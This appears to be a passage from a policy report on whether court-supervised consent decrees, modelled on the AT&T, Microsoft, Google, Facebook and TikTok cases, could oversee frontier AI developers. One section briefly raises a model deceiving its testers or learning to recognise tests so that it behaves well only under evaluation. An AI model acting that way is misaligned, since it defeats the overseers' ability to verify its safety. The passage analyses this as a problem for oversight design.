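The appeal was still pending when both houses of Congress passed the Telecommunications Act on February 1, 1996, and the president signed it a week later. The act let the regional companies sell long distance immediately to mobile customers, and to ordinary customers outside their regions. To sell it to ordinary customers inside its region, a company first had to meet a set of conditions and get approval from the FCC. Congress kept the most important restriction in Greene's decree but gave the FCC the power to lift it.

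Because the Act preserved any permission that Greene had granted before it took effect, three regional companies asked the appeals court to make him rule quickly on everything still pending. The Justice Department objected that they wanted the freedoms in the new law plus whatever else they could get from a judge in the few days left. A similar rush seems likely if Congress ever replaces an AI decree with a statute, unless the statute also requires review of permissions already granted under the decree.

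The dates give a rough measure of how quickly the rules changed.

| Restriction | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T kept largely to regulated communications | 1956 | 1982 | Settlement of a new lawsuit |
| Regional companies kept out of businesses unrelated to telecommunications | 1984 | 1987 | Greene's review of the restrictions |
| Regional companies kept out of information services | 1984 | 1991 | Motion that no party opposed |
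| Regional companies kept out of mobile long distance | 1984 | 1995 in one area, 1996 elsewhere | Waiver, then statute |
| Regional companies kept out of ordinary long distance in their own regions | 1984 | After 1996, with FCC approval | Statute |

A decree supervised by a judge with a procedure for waivers clearly kept pace with technology better than the 1956 decree, which had no comparable process and stayed in place for 26 years. The court's advantage over Congress was smaller. Judge Greene changed the rules on information services about four and a half years before Congress passed its reform. He was nine months ahead on mobile long distance, but his waiver was useful in only one area, and part of his delay came from waiting for Congress. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress at the time that going through the court was "a second-best alternative" to legislation.

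Even the faster of these changes would be slow for AI, because a developer can release several models while a judge considers one motion.

### What the delays cost

By the mid-1990s, critics of the waiver system said requests waited an average of two and a half years at the Justice Department, compared with about five months for those pending in 1984. The department disputed the blame, saying that regional companies often narrowed their requests during the review to win its support, and that they could have taken the original version to the judge as soon as they knew its position. The companies did have that option, but using it would have meant facing the department as an opponent in court.

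Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent‐seeking under the modification of final judgment*, compared the cost of making the companies wait with the benefit of having officials review their plans. The Justice Department and the court eventually approved most requests. If those approvals were correct, the public had waited for services that should have been available earlier. The benefit of the review came from the few harmful plans it stopped. Rubin and Dezhbakhsh concluded that the cost of delay was much larger than any reasonable estimate of this benefit, even assuming every decision was right.

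Even with that assumption, which seems generous to the process, the calculation can miss much of what the process achieved. Companies knew the test in advance, so they had little reason to submit plans that would obviously fail, and they changed other plans to satisfy the department. An approved waiver might have been harmless only because of the conditions attached to it. A high approval rate is therefore consistent with either a pointless review or one that companies took seriously. The cost estimate is also uncertain, because it depends on how much customers would have valued services that nobody had yet sold them. The study is therefore better evidence that delay was expensive than that the restrictions did more harm than good.

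Rubin and Dezhbakhsh add the costs of uncertainty and of rent-seeking (spending money to win favourable treatment instead of making something customers want). The waiver system gave AT&T and MCI good reasons to do this, because every month of delay kept seven large companies out of their market and an objection cost them little more than lawyers' fees. In 1994, while AT&T was opposing the regional companies' attempt to combine mobile and long-distance service, it asked Greene for permission to buy the mobile company McCaw, and he agreed. A separate proposed decree did require AT&T to give other long-distance carriers equal access to McCaw's customers.

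AT&T's objections could be both profitable and correct. Greene agreed with AT&T that the regional companies controlled the lines that almost every long-distance mobile call used. A competitor is often the first to notice a real danger, because it is the likely victim. But under the decree, AT&T gained from objecting whether or not its objection was sound. An AI decree could let rivals submit evidence without allowing their opposition to change the legal test, and could set a deadline for each stage of the review. Greene's 90-day limit suggests that the department could meet a deadline when the question was fairly simple.

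### Protecting competitors while they grew

Greene thought his critics had forgotten why the restrictions existed. He didn't want to keep them forever, but he thought lifting them before customers had a real alternative to the regional companies' lines would recreate the old AT&T in seven pieces. On this view, a long wait is partly deliberate, because it gives new competitors time to build networks and find customers. The regional companies argued in 1995 that this had already happened in mobile service, but their own figure of at least 90% suggests they made that claim too soon.

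This defence is strongest for ordinary long distance. The break-up took away AT&T's reason to mistreat MCI, since AT&T no longer owned the local lines. But if the regional companies had been free to sell long distance in 1984, they would have had the same reason to mistreat both MCI and AT&T. The break-up could therefore work only if the regional companies were kept out of long distance, and someone had to decide when it was safe to lift that restriction. Congress seems to have accepted this argument in 1996, when it kept the restriction for each region until the FCC was satisfied, although it was also seeking a compromise between two powerful groups of companies.

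Greene credited the decree with impressive results. Long-distance prices had fallen by about 50% after inflation in the eleven years since the break-up, with expert estimates ranging from 40% to 65%. He also pointed to fax machines, voice mail and the internet, and recalled that the old Bell System supplied only telephones that were "rotary and black". But Greene was judging his own work, and comparing prices before and after the break-up doesn't establish what would have happened without it. Robinson, Verveer and colleagues point out that the economic, political and legal changes behind the new telephone industry began long before the break-up. Technology was also making calls cheaper to carry.

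The decline in prices is even weaker evidence for the waiver system. Most of the decree's benefit to competition probably came from the break-up, the ban on long distance and the duty to connect every carrier equally. The break-up was a single event, and the ban was a simple rule that applied from the first day. The waivers came later and gradually relaxed the rules. If they were too slow, as seems likely for mobile phones, prices fell despite the waiver system.

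One-time terms can also lose their effect. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T, its former parent. The U.S. District Court (2007) approved the settlement that let the merger stand. No judge still had Judge Greene's role of asking whether local and long-distance service needed to be separate. By then, mobile phones and the internet had changed the industry so much that the separation mattered far less than it had in 1984.

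For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the patent licence would be an order to hand over a fixed set of data or sell a particular business. A judge could enforce it once and would rarely need to revise it. A rule about which products the developer may release, or which tests it must run first, would be more like the restrictions on the regional companies, and someone would have to keep deciding whether it still made sense. When they write the decree, the parties could at least set the standard for changing such a rule and require reviews on fixed dates that no official can skip.

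## Can a court see inside a technical firm? Microsoft and Google

A judge can order a software company to share its technology with rivals, but can't easily tell from the company's own reports whether it has obeyed. To address this, judges in the Microsoft case and later the Google search case each appointed a technical committee, a panel of experts with access to the company's engineers and source code. Microsoft's committee worked until 2011 and left a long record. Google's is new, but its powers extend to Google DeepMind, so it is the closest existing example of court-ordered inspection of a frontier AI developer.

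### Microsoft's protocols

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, and they won at trial. An appeals court upheld much of the ruling but set aside the order to break up the company, and the department then settled. In November 2002, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement as a consent decree and imposed a similar judgment, after litigation, for the states that had refused to settle. Both orders were supposed to last five years.

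One of the orders' main terms required Microsoft to document and license its protocols, the rules governing messages between Windows personal computers and servers. In a typical office, a server stored files and checked passwords for these computers. A rival could sell that office a server only if it knew the protocols.

The plaintiffs and Microsoft each picked one member of a three-person technical committee, those two picked the third, and the court appointed all three. Members had to be experts in software design and programming. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee opened offices near Microsoft's, interviewed employees, regularly read source code and installed software to monitor data traffic. By 2006 the members and their staff numbered 40. They tested Windows Vista and Internet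 Explorer 7 before Microsoft released them and met regularly with the judge.

Arnao and colleagues wrote their account as advice for the Google committee. The contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which could gain from strict enforcement against Google. They have some reason to present the Microsoft committee as a success, but many of their details come from status reports filed with the court.

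Those details include a struggle over the protocol documents. The original estimate for producing them was nine months, but the work went on for years. Microsoft had never systematically written down how its systems communicated, and some of the engineers who knew had left. The company had ten people on the job at first and 800 by late 2008, although a parallel European case accounted for some of that growth.

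A project called Troika, launched in 2005, compared the documents with real traffic between Windows computers and servers. It used parsers, which are programs that decode messages according to a written description. If a parser built from Microsoft's description could not decode a real message, the description was probably wrong or incomplete. Microsoft told the judge that it had drastically underestimated Troika's "complexity, cost, and duration", and the committee began supervising the project.

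Reviewers eventually found thousands of faults in the documents. The committee gave Microsoft seven days to deal with a high-priority fault and 17 days for a medium-priority one, and response times fell. When Microsoft's corrections were inadequate, the committee sometimes wrote the documentation itself, and Microsoft adopted some of it unchanged. This probably got rivals their documents sooner, but it also meant that the committee was doing part of Microsoft's work and might later have to judge its own drafting.

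The delays extended the supervision from five years to eight and a half. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to two more years of the protocol terms. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other terms to match, because the documents still weren't ready and she had expected the terms to work together. Another agreed extension kept the orders in force until May 2011. This supports retained jurisdiction, because Microsoft couldn't escape the protocol terms by being slow. But a company that wanted to sell servers in 2003 still had to wait years for reliable documents.

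The committee's record is fairly good evidence that outside monitors can find faults themselves. Besides investigating complaints, the committee found faults through its own testing, including in products that competitors had not yet seen. The orders' effect on competition is much less clear. Windows still ran on roughly nine in ten personal computers when the orders expired. Internet Explorer had lost many users to Firefox and Google's Chrome, and the orders may have helped by limiting Microsoft's power to shut such products out, but better browsers and the growth of the web could explain the change just as well.

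### A judgment Google did not agree to

The search order is a litigated judgment. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He held a second trial on remedies, and in September 2025 he described the remedies he wanted and told the two sides to write them up in a joint text. They sent him competing drafts instead, so he chose between them clause by clause. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) contains the resulting terms, and the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives his reasons.

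| Question | Plaintiffs' draft | Google's draft | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI products does it cover? | Anything that uses generative AI | A few narrowly defined products | Products with answering general questions among their principal functions |
| Must rivals requalify every year? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May rivals sell or share Google's data? | No advance ban | No | Only if the committee or court permits it |
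| How long can rivals license Google's search results? | Five years | Five years, or until the judgment ends if that is sooner | Five years |
| May the committee read source code? | Yes | No such power | Yes |
| Is there a general ban on exclusive contracts? | Yes | No | No |

Mehta tended to side with Google where it had identified a plausible risk to users' data, and with the plaintiffs where Google's wording might have let it avoid the order. Where the evidence left him in doubt, he deferred to the plaintiffs, because once the government has proved an antitrust violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour. A developer settling without a finding against it would be in a stronger position, because it could refuse a term it disliked and the plaintiff would have to decide whether that term was worth a trial.

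The judgment took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years unless the court extends it or ends it early. For four years after it expires, the plaintiffs can still sue over violations that occurred while it was in force, and can ask for at least four more years of compliance.

#### Generative AI

The government filed the search case in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. By the second trial, chatbots had become a threat to search engines, and Mehta wanted to stop Google from using its old tactics to win the chatbot market. Google argued that AI had played no part in the violation, and it wanted to keep the right to require phone makers to install Gemini if they wanted Google Maps. Mehta refused, reasoning that an order can cover conduct of the same type as the violation even when the product is new.

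He still rejected the plaintiffs' definition, which would have covered AI features in Gmail and Google Photos. The final wording covers a product if one of its main functions is answering "information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics." This includes the Gemini app. It probably doesn't include an agent that only writes software, however capable or dangerous, because the definition depends on whether a product competes with search.

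#### Data for rivals

Google must give qualified competitors a list of the pages in its web index, with the dates it first saw and last visited each page and a spam score. It must also share the data from users' searches that it uses to build and run two of its models, GLUE and RankEmbed. Competitors pay Google the marginal cost of supplying both sets of data. Google does not have to share its algorithms or ranking signals. Competitors can also show Google's search results in their own products, for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a declining share after that.

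Google cannot share any user data until the plaintiffs, advised by the committee, have settled the privacy safeguards. Google then has up to six months to build them. The Microsoft case showed that such estimates can be badly wrong when a company did not design its systems to share anything.

To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards, agree to audits, show that it plans to compete and pose no risk to national security. It must prove all this again every year. The plaintiffs called yearly recertification "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to audit a company that looked suspicious. Mehta thought an audit would come too late, after a company had already misused people's search histories. His argument applies at least as well to AI models, and would favour checking a model before its release over investigating it after an accident.

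### The committee and the right to object

Google's technical committee has five members. The Justice Department, Google and a group of states led by Colorado each choose one, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. Members can interview employees, copy documents, inspect buildings and get reasonable access to any system that Google's staff can use. They can also study the company's source code and algorithms. Google pays for all of this, including any staff the committee hires.

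The committee reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. If it suspects that Google is breaking or evading the judgment, it must tell the plaintiffs immediately. Its members can't speak publicly about the work, and nobody can make them testify about it. The judge sees the committee's reports mainly when a plaintiff uses them in an enforcement motion.

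A committee could therefore find a serious problem that government lawyers never take to the judge. The Google judgment offers some protection because dozens of states are also plaintiffs, and each can go to court after consulting the others. An AI decree with the Justice Department as the only plaintiff would lack that protection, unless it let the committee report directly to the judge.

Google may object to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires, and Judge Mehta must hear the objection. The plaintiffs had warned in writing that Google would use objections to "delay or stymie enforcement at every turn", but their lawyer conceded at a hearing that Google should have the right to object. Mehta wrote that he was "wary of being called in as a referee to the minutiae" of the judgment. Both sides promised to bring him only their most important disputes. He was sceptical,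 but he granted the right because both sides agreed on it.

A dispute reached Mehta within three months of the judgment taking effect. Competitors were going to give the committee confidential information, and Google wanted to see it to object properly. Google asked for everything the committee had considered, but the plaintiffs offered only what the committee had relied on. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) mostly adopted the plaintiffs' terms, because competitors might otherwise be afraid to speak to the committee. The Colorado group wanted to hide rivals' business plans even from Google's outside lawyers. Mehta instead let Google ask for a plan when it believes in good faith that it needs one to assess a competitor's certification.

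The parties raised the dispute on May 1, 2026, and Mehta decided it on May 29. That was faster than the ten months Judge Greene took to rule on mobile long distance, but Mehta's ruling settled only who could read which papers. Harder questions, such as how often Google must share user data, remained undecided. In a later filing, Google accused the Justice Department and the states of demanding measures beyond the remedies Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

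Google could also weaken the judgment without objecting to anything. Arnao and colleagues describe how, after the European Commission ruled against it over Android phones, Google gave users a choice of search engines but made the other search engines bid for places on the list. The auction favored those that made the most money per installation, and several of the winners were of poor quality. Google redesigned the list two years later to avoid a non-compliance case. Experts who can read internal documents and code have a much better chance of spotting a design like this early, but whether it breaks the order depends on what the order says.

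One clause of the search judgment handles delay well. If Google thinks a competitor has broken the terms for using its search advertisements, it must warn the committee and the plaintiffs before taking action. If the plaintiffs then go to court, Google must wait at least two weeks or, if the judge steps in, until the judge rules. An AI decree could keep a model off the market in the same way while a serious objection was pending, which would give the developer a reason to press for a quick decision.

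The appeals court could still overturn the whole arrangement. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the court to uphold Mehta's finding that Google broke the law, but to reverse his decision to let it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google is appealing too, and if it wins on liability, the committee loses its legal basis. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for argument as early as December 9. Arnao and colleagues note that neither side tried to stop the preparatory work during the appeal, so the appeal need not delay the supervisor's setup by a year or more.

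### The advertising technology ruling

In the government's other case against Google, Judge Leonie Brinkema issued a two-page order on September 2, 2026. The order rejected the sale of AdX, Google's advertising exchange, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. It also rejected a proposal to make Google publish the code that decides the final auction in DFP, its software for websites. PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* reports that Brinkema accepted most of the proposed behavioural remedies with changes and gave the parties thirty days to submit a joint final judgment.

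Inspection matters more because she refused to have the auction code published. Websites and competitors can't check the code themselves for signs that Google is favouring itself, so they depend on whoever supervises Google having access to the code and the skill to interpret it.

The Department of Justice (2026) says that the ruling requires close integration between Google's products and those of its rivals. That requirement resembles Microsoft's duty to open its protocols more than a transfer of search data. A connection between two advertising systems can exist but be too slow or too poorly documented to use, and Google has little reason to make it work well. An overseer would need to test the connection repeatedly, as Microsoft's committee tested documents against real traffic.

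Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight*, treats oversight as central to the ruling, while critics who wanted a break-up, including Vaheesan and Montoya, think Google has kept too much power for such remedies to matter. The strength of the oversight depends more on the final judgment than on the opinion, which explains the judgment but does not bind the company, as Mehta reminded the parties in the search case. The September 2025 opinion in that case announced a technical committee, but the parties then fought for months over whether the committee could read source code and whether Google could challenge the committee's advice.

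Appeals may slow this case as well. The Justice Department left itself room to appeal over the break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Publishers with their own claims against Google oppose its attempt to pause a trial in New York, arguing that Google's appeal should not delay their case, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

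### Could a committee judge AI safety claims?

Mehta defined "Google" broadly enough to include Google DeepMind, so that Google could not avoid the judgment by moving work to a sister company. The search committee can therefore read Gemini's code and question people who build it. But it can use these powers only to check compliance with a search judgment. If a member discovered that a new model had deceived its testers, the judgment would not require an investigation, and the confidentiality rules would let the member tell only Google, the plaintiffs, the court and the committee's own people.

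A safety decree could give a committee that job, and the committee could probably do some of it well. Suppose a developer promises to run certain tests before each release, monitor all the AI agents it uses internally, and limit who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An inspector with access to logs and systems can check each of these promises, and Microsoft's committee did comparable work for years.

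However, that committee could compare Microsoft's documents with real network traffic. Nothing equivalent exists for checking a claim that a model will not turn against its developer's wishes in a situation nobody has tried. Good behaviour in tests is some evidence for the claim, but one would also expect it from a model that had learned to recognise tests.

A developer might claim, for example, that its latest model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the developer did not intend. A committee could reasonably agree mainly because the model was not yet capable of that much damage, and it could check much of this by giving the model difficult tasks. But this would give the committee little evidence about whether the developer's safeguards worked or whether training had given the model the right aims.

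Access to internal records would still make such a review useful. If the developer's published account of its monitoring left out the cases where the monitoring failed, someone who read only that account would be too optimistic. A committee that could read the logs might find the missing cases.

A court-appointed committee could get more access than METR, which depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A developer under a decree would risk contempt if it refused to hand over a document the order entitled the committee to see. More access would probably settle many questions about monitoring and security, but it would do less to show whether a model's good behaviour will last, because the developer doesn't know that either.

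Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities also weakens with each more capable model. A committee would have to repeat its assessment each time, so yearly reviews like those for Google's competitors would be too infrequent. The committee would need to start work before a model was finished, as Microsoft's committee did with Windows Vista.

A technical committee could be hard to staff. Unless the court makes an exception, the Google judgment excludes anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, and bars members from working for either until a year after they leave. The judgment counts every provider of a general-purpose chatbot in the United States as a competitor, so the rule also covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Applied to a safety committee, it would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models, and a year away is a serious drawback in a field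 that changes so fast. A weaker rule would attract more experts but would have members inspecting their recent or future colleagues.

Even with an excellent committee, the judge would face a hard decision when its findings were inconclusive. Mehta refused to include a general ban on exclusive contracts because an order must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. An order to keep the risk of catastrophe low would be vaguer still, and a judge could hardly punish a developer because experts had doubts. The parties could avoid this problem by stating in the decree who bears the burden of proof. An inconclusive review would then delay the model if the developer had to satisfy the committee before a release, but allow the release if the committee had to prove danger.

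## Who can loosen a decree? Capture and renegotiation

The technical committee in the Google search case can find a breach of the judgment, but government lawyers decide whether to act on it, and their successors could agree to end the judgment early. When an order lasts for years, people have many chances to weaken it. Some changes are sensible because a term may no longer serve its purpose, but others are capture, in which supervision comes to serve the supervised company, its rivals or political officials instead of the public.

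A justified update to a decree and a change won through capture can look the same from outside, since both may leave the company with fewer duties. Anyone defending an update should be able to name what has changed since the parties signed and explain why a particular term is no longer needed. The Supreme Court's *Rufo* test requires roughly this. Evidence of capture usually comes from how the change was made, and often an innocent explanation must be ruled out.

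| Who gains | Evidence that would suggest capture | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The supervised company | Its inspector misses problems that the company knew about, or terms loosen after private lobbying | The order asked the inspector the wrong question |
| Its rivals | They win terms that protect their own sales without helping customers | They noticed a real danger first because they were its likely victims |
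| Political officials | They overrule their staff, conceal meetings or trade supervision for something they want | Voters elected people with a different policy |

Rivals usually leave the clearest record because they object in public, as AT&T did when the regional telephone companies asked for waivers. Companies and officials can do more in private, and they can weaken an order without changing its text by choosing a lenient inspector or ignoring a bad report.

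### How Facebook passed its privacy assessments

In 2012 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the order barred further misrepresentations and required a privacy programme covering current and future products. It also required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to examine the programme every two years. This was an agency order, so no judge had to approve it.

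Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but its own leaders and veterans saw potential conflicts of interest, according to the Daily Herald. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, said the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme as the company's managers had described it in a document called "Management's Assertion". *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), by Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, classed such reviews as attestations, which rely on a company's own assertions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly distinguishes audits, which measure a company against criteria fixed in advance, from these assessments, which certified that a company met a standard it had set for itself. A congressional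 staffer quoted in MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* said that an assessor would check whether new employees sat through a training session, but not whether they followed the rules afterwards.

PwC, Facebook's assessor, reported that the company's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" in the two years ending in February 2017. The privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the report through a freedom of information request. By the end of those two years, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, so it knew during the period PwC assessed.

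This fits the first row of the table, but bad drafting explains much of it. An honest assessor could have confirmed that Facebook had a policy for disciplining app developers without asking whether Facebook applied it fairly. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had punished developers less severely when they brought in significant revenue. Google's assessments under a similar order were no more useful to the FTC. The agency took action less than a year after Google signed, but because the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when both companies settled, told MLex that the agency would probably write the assessments differently now.

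An AI developer could easily buy the same sort of reassurance. If a decree let it write its own safety policy and hire a firm to confirm that it followed the policy, a favorable report would be weak evidence that the policy prevented accidents.

### A stricter assessor and a fight over control

The FTC began investigating Facebook again in 2018. The next year it alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about who could see their data and by failing to run an adequate privacy programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it was too weak.

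Under the new order, Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it, and report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. Facebook still hired the assessor, but the FTC had to approve its choice. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the assessor's reports went to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board, and had to identify gaps in the privacy programme.

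The new assessor, Protiviti, did find gaps and weaknesses. One was that Facebook still needed to "fully establish and mature" independent privacy standards and oversight, according to MLex, which received a copy with the details redacted. Facebook hired both assessors, so Protiviti's more critical report suggests that an assessor's instructions matter more than who pays. But the difference may also have had other causes. Protiviti was examining a programme only months old, which was bound to have gaps, and after Cambridge Analytica no assessor would have wanted to be the next to miss something.

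In May 2023 the FTC acted on the findings by proposing strict limits on how Meta, formerly Facebook, could use data from children and teenagers. The proposal would also have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. A safety decree for an AI developer might contain almost the same rule. Meta complained that the FTC had surprised it with more than 800 changes, according to MLex's *Answering Meta, US FTC says it didn't exceed its authority*.

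Three and a half years later, the two sides are still arguing about who has the power to make those changes, because of odd drafting in the 2020 settlement. Judge Timothy Kelly signed a five-page order that made Facebook pay the $5 billion and consent to a new FTC order. The privacy duties were in a document attached to his order, which the FTC issued as its own order four days later. If the duties belong only to the FTC's order, the agency can try to change them under its own procedure. If they are also part of Kelly's order, Meta can argue that only he can change them.

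Kelly ruled in 2023 that he had not ordered Meta to follow the attachment and had no jurisdiction over it. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (Randolph, 2025), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed him. The text was ambiguous, so the court looked at what Kelly had written when he approved the settlement. He had praised the order for its precise obligations and deadlines, all of which were in the attachment, and had warned Facebook that he would punish further violations more harshly. The court sent the case back to him to decide whether the FTC could proceed.

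Meta renewed its request to stop the agency, arguing that the FTC "may not modify a final judgment entered by an Article III court", according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. Article III of the Constitution establishes the federal courts. The government replied in April 2026 that Meta had settled knowing that a statute lets the FTC modify its own orders and an appeals court review the changes afterwards, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). At a hearing in November 2026, Meta's lawyer told Kelly that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

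Both arguments are reasonable. Meta's 2012 agreement expressly accepted that the FTC could modify the order, and at an FTC (2024) hearing its lawyer pointed out that the 2020 order had no such clause. The government can answer that the agency did not need Meta's permission to use a power Congress had given it. It matters whether the FTC or a judge decides, because the statute lets the FTC change an order whenever the public interest requires it, while a judge would probably require a significant change in circumstances.

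Politics has affected this dispute less than some people expected. After Trump won the 2024 election, Insurance Journal (2024) noted that a Republican majority at the FTC could drop the attempt to change Meta's order. Instead, the agency's new chair agreed that the FTC had the authority to make the change, according to MLex's *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*, and government lawyers were still defending the proceeding in 2026. This is evidence against the idea that a friendly administration rescued Meta. But defending the power to change an order is easier than using it, and Meta has kept operating under the old terms.

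New Mexico pursued Meta outside the federal order. In September 2026 a jury there found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, including about its investigation of outside app developers after Cambridge Analytica, Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the federal penalty, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. When several governments have the power to sue, a company that has captured or outlasted one of them can still be sued by the others.

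### Live Nation and two sets of enforcers

Live Nation's 2010 decree let it buy Ticketmaster but barred it from punishing venues that used a different ticket seller. The ban was hard to enforce because Live Nation also promotes concerts. A venue that dropped Ticketmaster could lose tours without anyone putting a threat in writing, and a venue that complained risked losing them too.

The decree was due to expire in 2020. That year the Justice Department obtained modifications that extended it by five and a half years and added an independent monitor and a penalty of $1 million for each further violation. The department still sued in 2024 to break up the company. Much of the conduct in the new case, such as long exclusive contracts with venues, lay outside the decree, so a better monitor could not have stopped it.

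This history looks more like neglect and narrow drafting than capture. The department took almost ten years to act, but it then tightened the decree, which a captured agency would have had little reason to do.

The ending of the federal case is more suspicious. The remaining states won a jury verdict in April 2026, which showed that federal officials had settled a case that was at least partly winnable. The officials could reply that nobody knew this when they settled, and that a settlement can bring relief sooner than a verdict followed by appeals. Whatever happens to the settlement in Tunney Act review, the states can use the verdict to ask the trial judge for a stronger remedy.

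### Officials who settle over their staff's objections

Hewlett Packard Enterprise's settlement over its purchase of Juniper has more of the signs in the table's last row. Senior officials overruled the staff, and the company failed to disclose a lobbyist's conversations with the department. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department dismissed in July 2025, said in a speech the following month that well-connected lobbyists had won the settlement. The department said it had settled on the merits.

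The settlement may still have an innocent explanation. The government might have lost at trial, and HPE's meetings with the CIA and the Defense Department suggest that national security was a real consideration. But someone with good reasons for a settlement has little to lose by disclosing who asked for it.

### An order against an AI company that lasted a year

Officials had a much easier task with Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the customer reviews Rytr's tool generated contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted them would probably deceive readers. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC finalised an order barring it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

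The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025, after about one year of the 20 that FTC orders usually last. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC concluded that this order did, and that the original complaint had not established a violation of the law.

Control of the commission had changed in that year, but very little about Rytr or fake reviews had. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the Rytr complaint as a commissioner, was now chair. His dissent makes secret influence an unlikely explanation, because he had given his reasons in public before he had the power to act on them. Some people would also call the cancellation a correction, because the order banned a whole service, including honest uses such as helping real customers write up their opinions, and the FTC had not shown that any particular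 review deceived anyone.

Rytr's case is a bad sign for anyone who wants an agency order to restrain a frontier AI developer for decades. The FTC canceled the order without needing a judge's approval. Nobody had to prove that circumstances had changed, and people who might have relied on the order had no practical way to defend it. If the next commission wants the restriction back, it will have to bring a new case.

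### The price of ending TikTok's decree

A judge oversaw the Musical.ly decree, and he was much harder to persuade. In 2024 the Justice Department accused TikTok, which had absorbed Musical.ly, of violating both the 2019 decree and the children's privacy law, according to Mediaite's *TikTok Coughs Up $400M to Settle DOJ Children's Privacy Lawsuit*. In August 2026 the two sides announced a $400 million settlement, under which TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court ended the decree.

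Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, points out that the $100 million attached to lifting the order could mean either that the government held out for more money or that TikTok thought being free of the decree was worth that much. The decree's reporting and record-keeping duties had only about three years left and should cost far less than $100 million, so TikTok may have been paying to avoid the threat of contempt. The figure could also be somewhat arbitrary, if the parties first settled on a total of $400 million and divided it up later.

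The government's stated reason for ending the decree was that TikTok had changed its ownership, management, compliance staff and privacy practices since 2024. In January 2026 TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had agreed to put the American business into a joint venture with majority American ownership. The venture told the court that it asked all users for their date of birth and had systems for finding children who lied about it. The age checks are relevant to a children's privacy decree, but the change in ownership is less so because an American company can also collect children's data illegally.

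Judge George Wu wrote in a tentative ruling that without more detail he could not find that ending the TikTok consent decree was "suitably tailored to the asserted change in circumstance", according to CP24's *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026). At a hearing on September 21, he said he would not end it just because the Justice Department asked him to, Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes the ruling as a rejection of the whole settlement, while Law360 describes only his refusal to end the decree.

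In May, ABC News reported that the administration planned to spend the money on the president's "beautification" projects in Washington, and that White House officials had spent weeks discussing whether this was legal. *US nears $400m settlement with TikTok over child privacy* (Dawn, 2026) relayed the report and said that the White House declined to comment. ABC relied on unnamed sources, and the administration might have dropped the plan by August. If the report was right, though, officials stood to gain $100 million for a favoured project by persuading a judge to stop supervising a company they had accused of breaking the decree. Even without proof of a corrupt motive, a payment should not depend on ending supervision.

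### Clearing out old judgments

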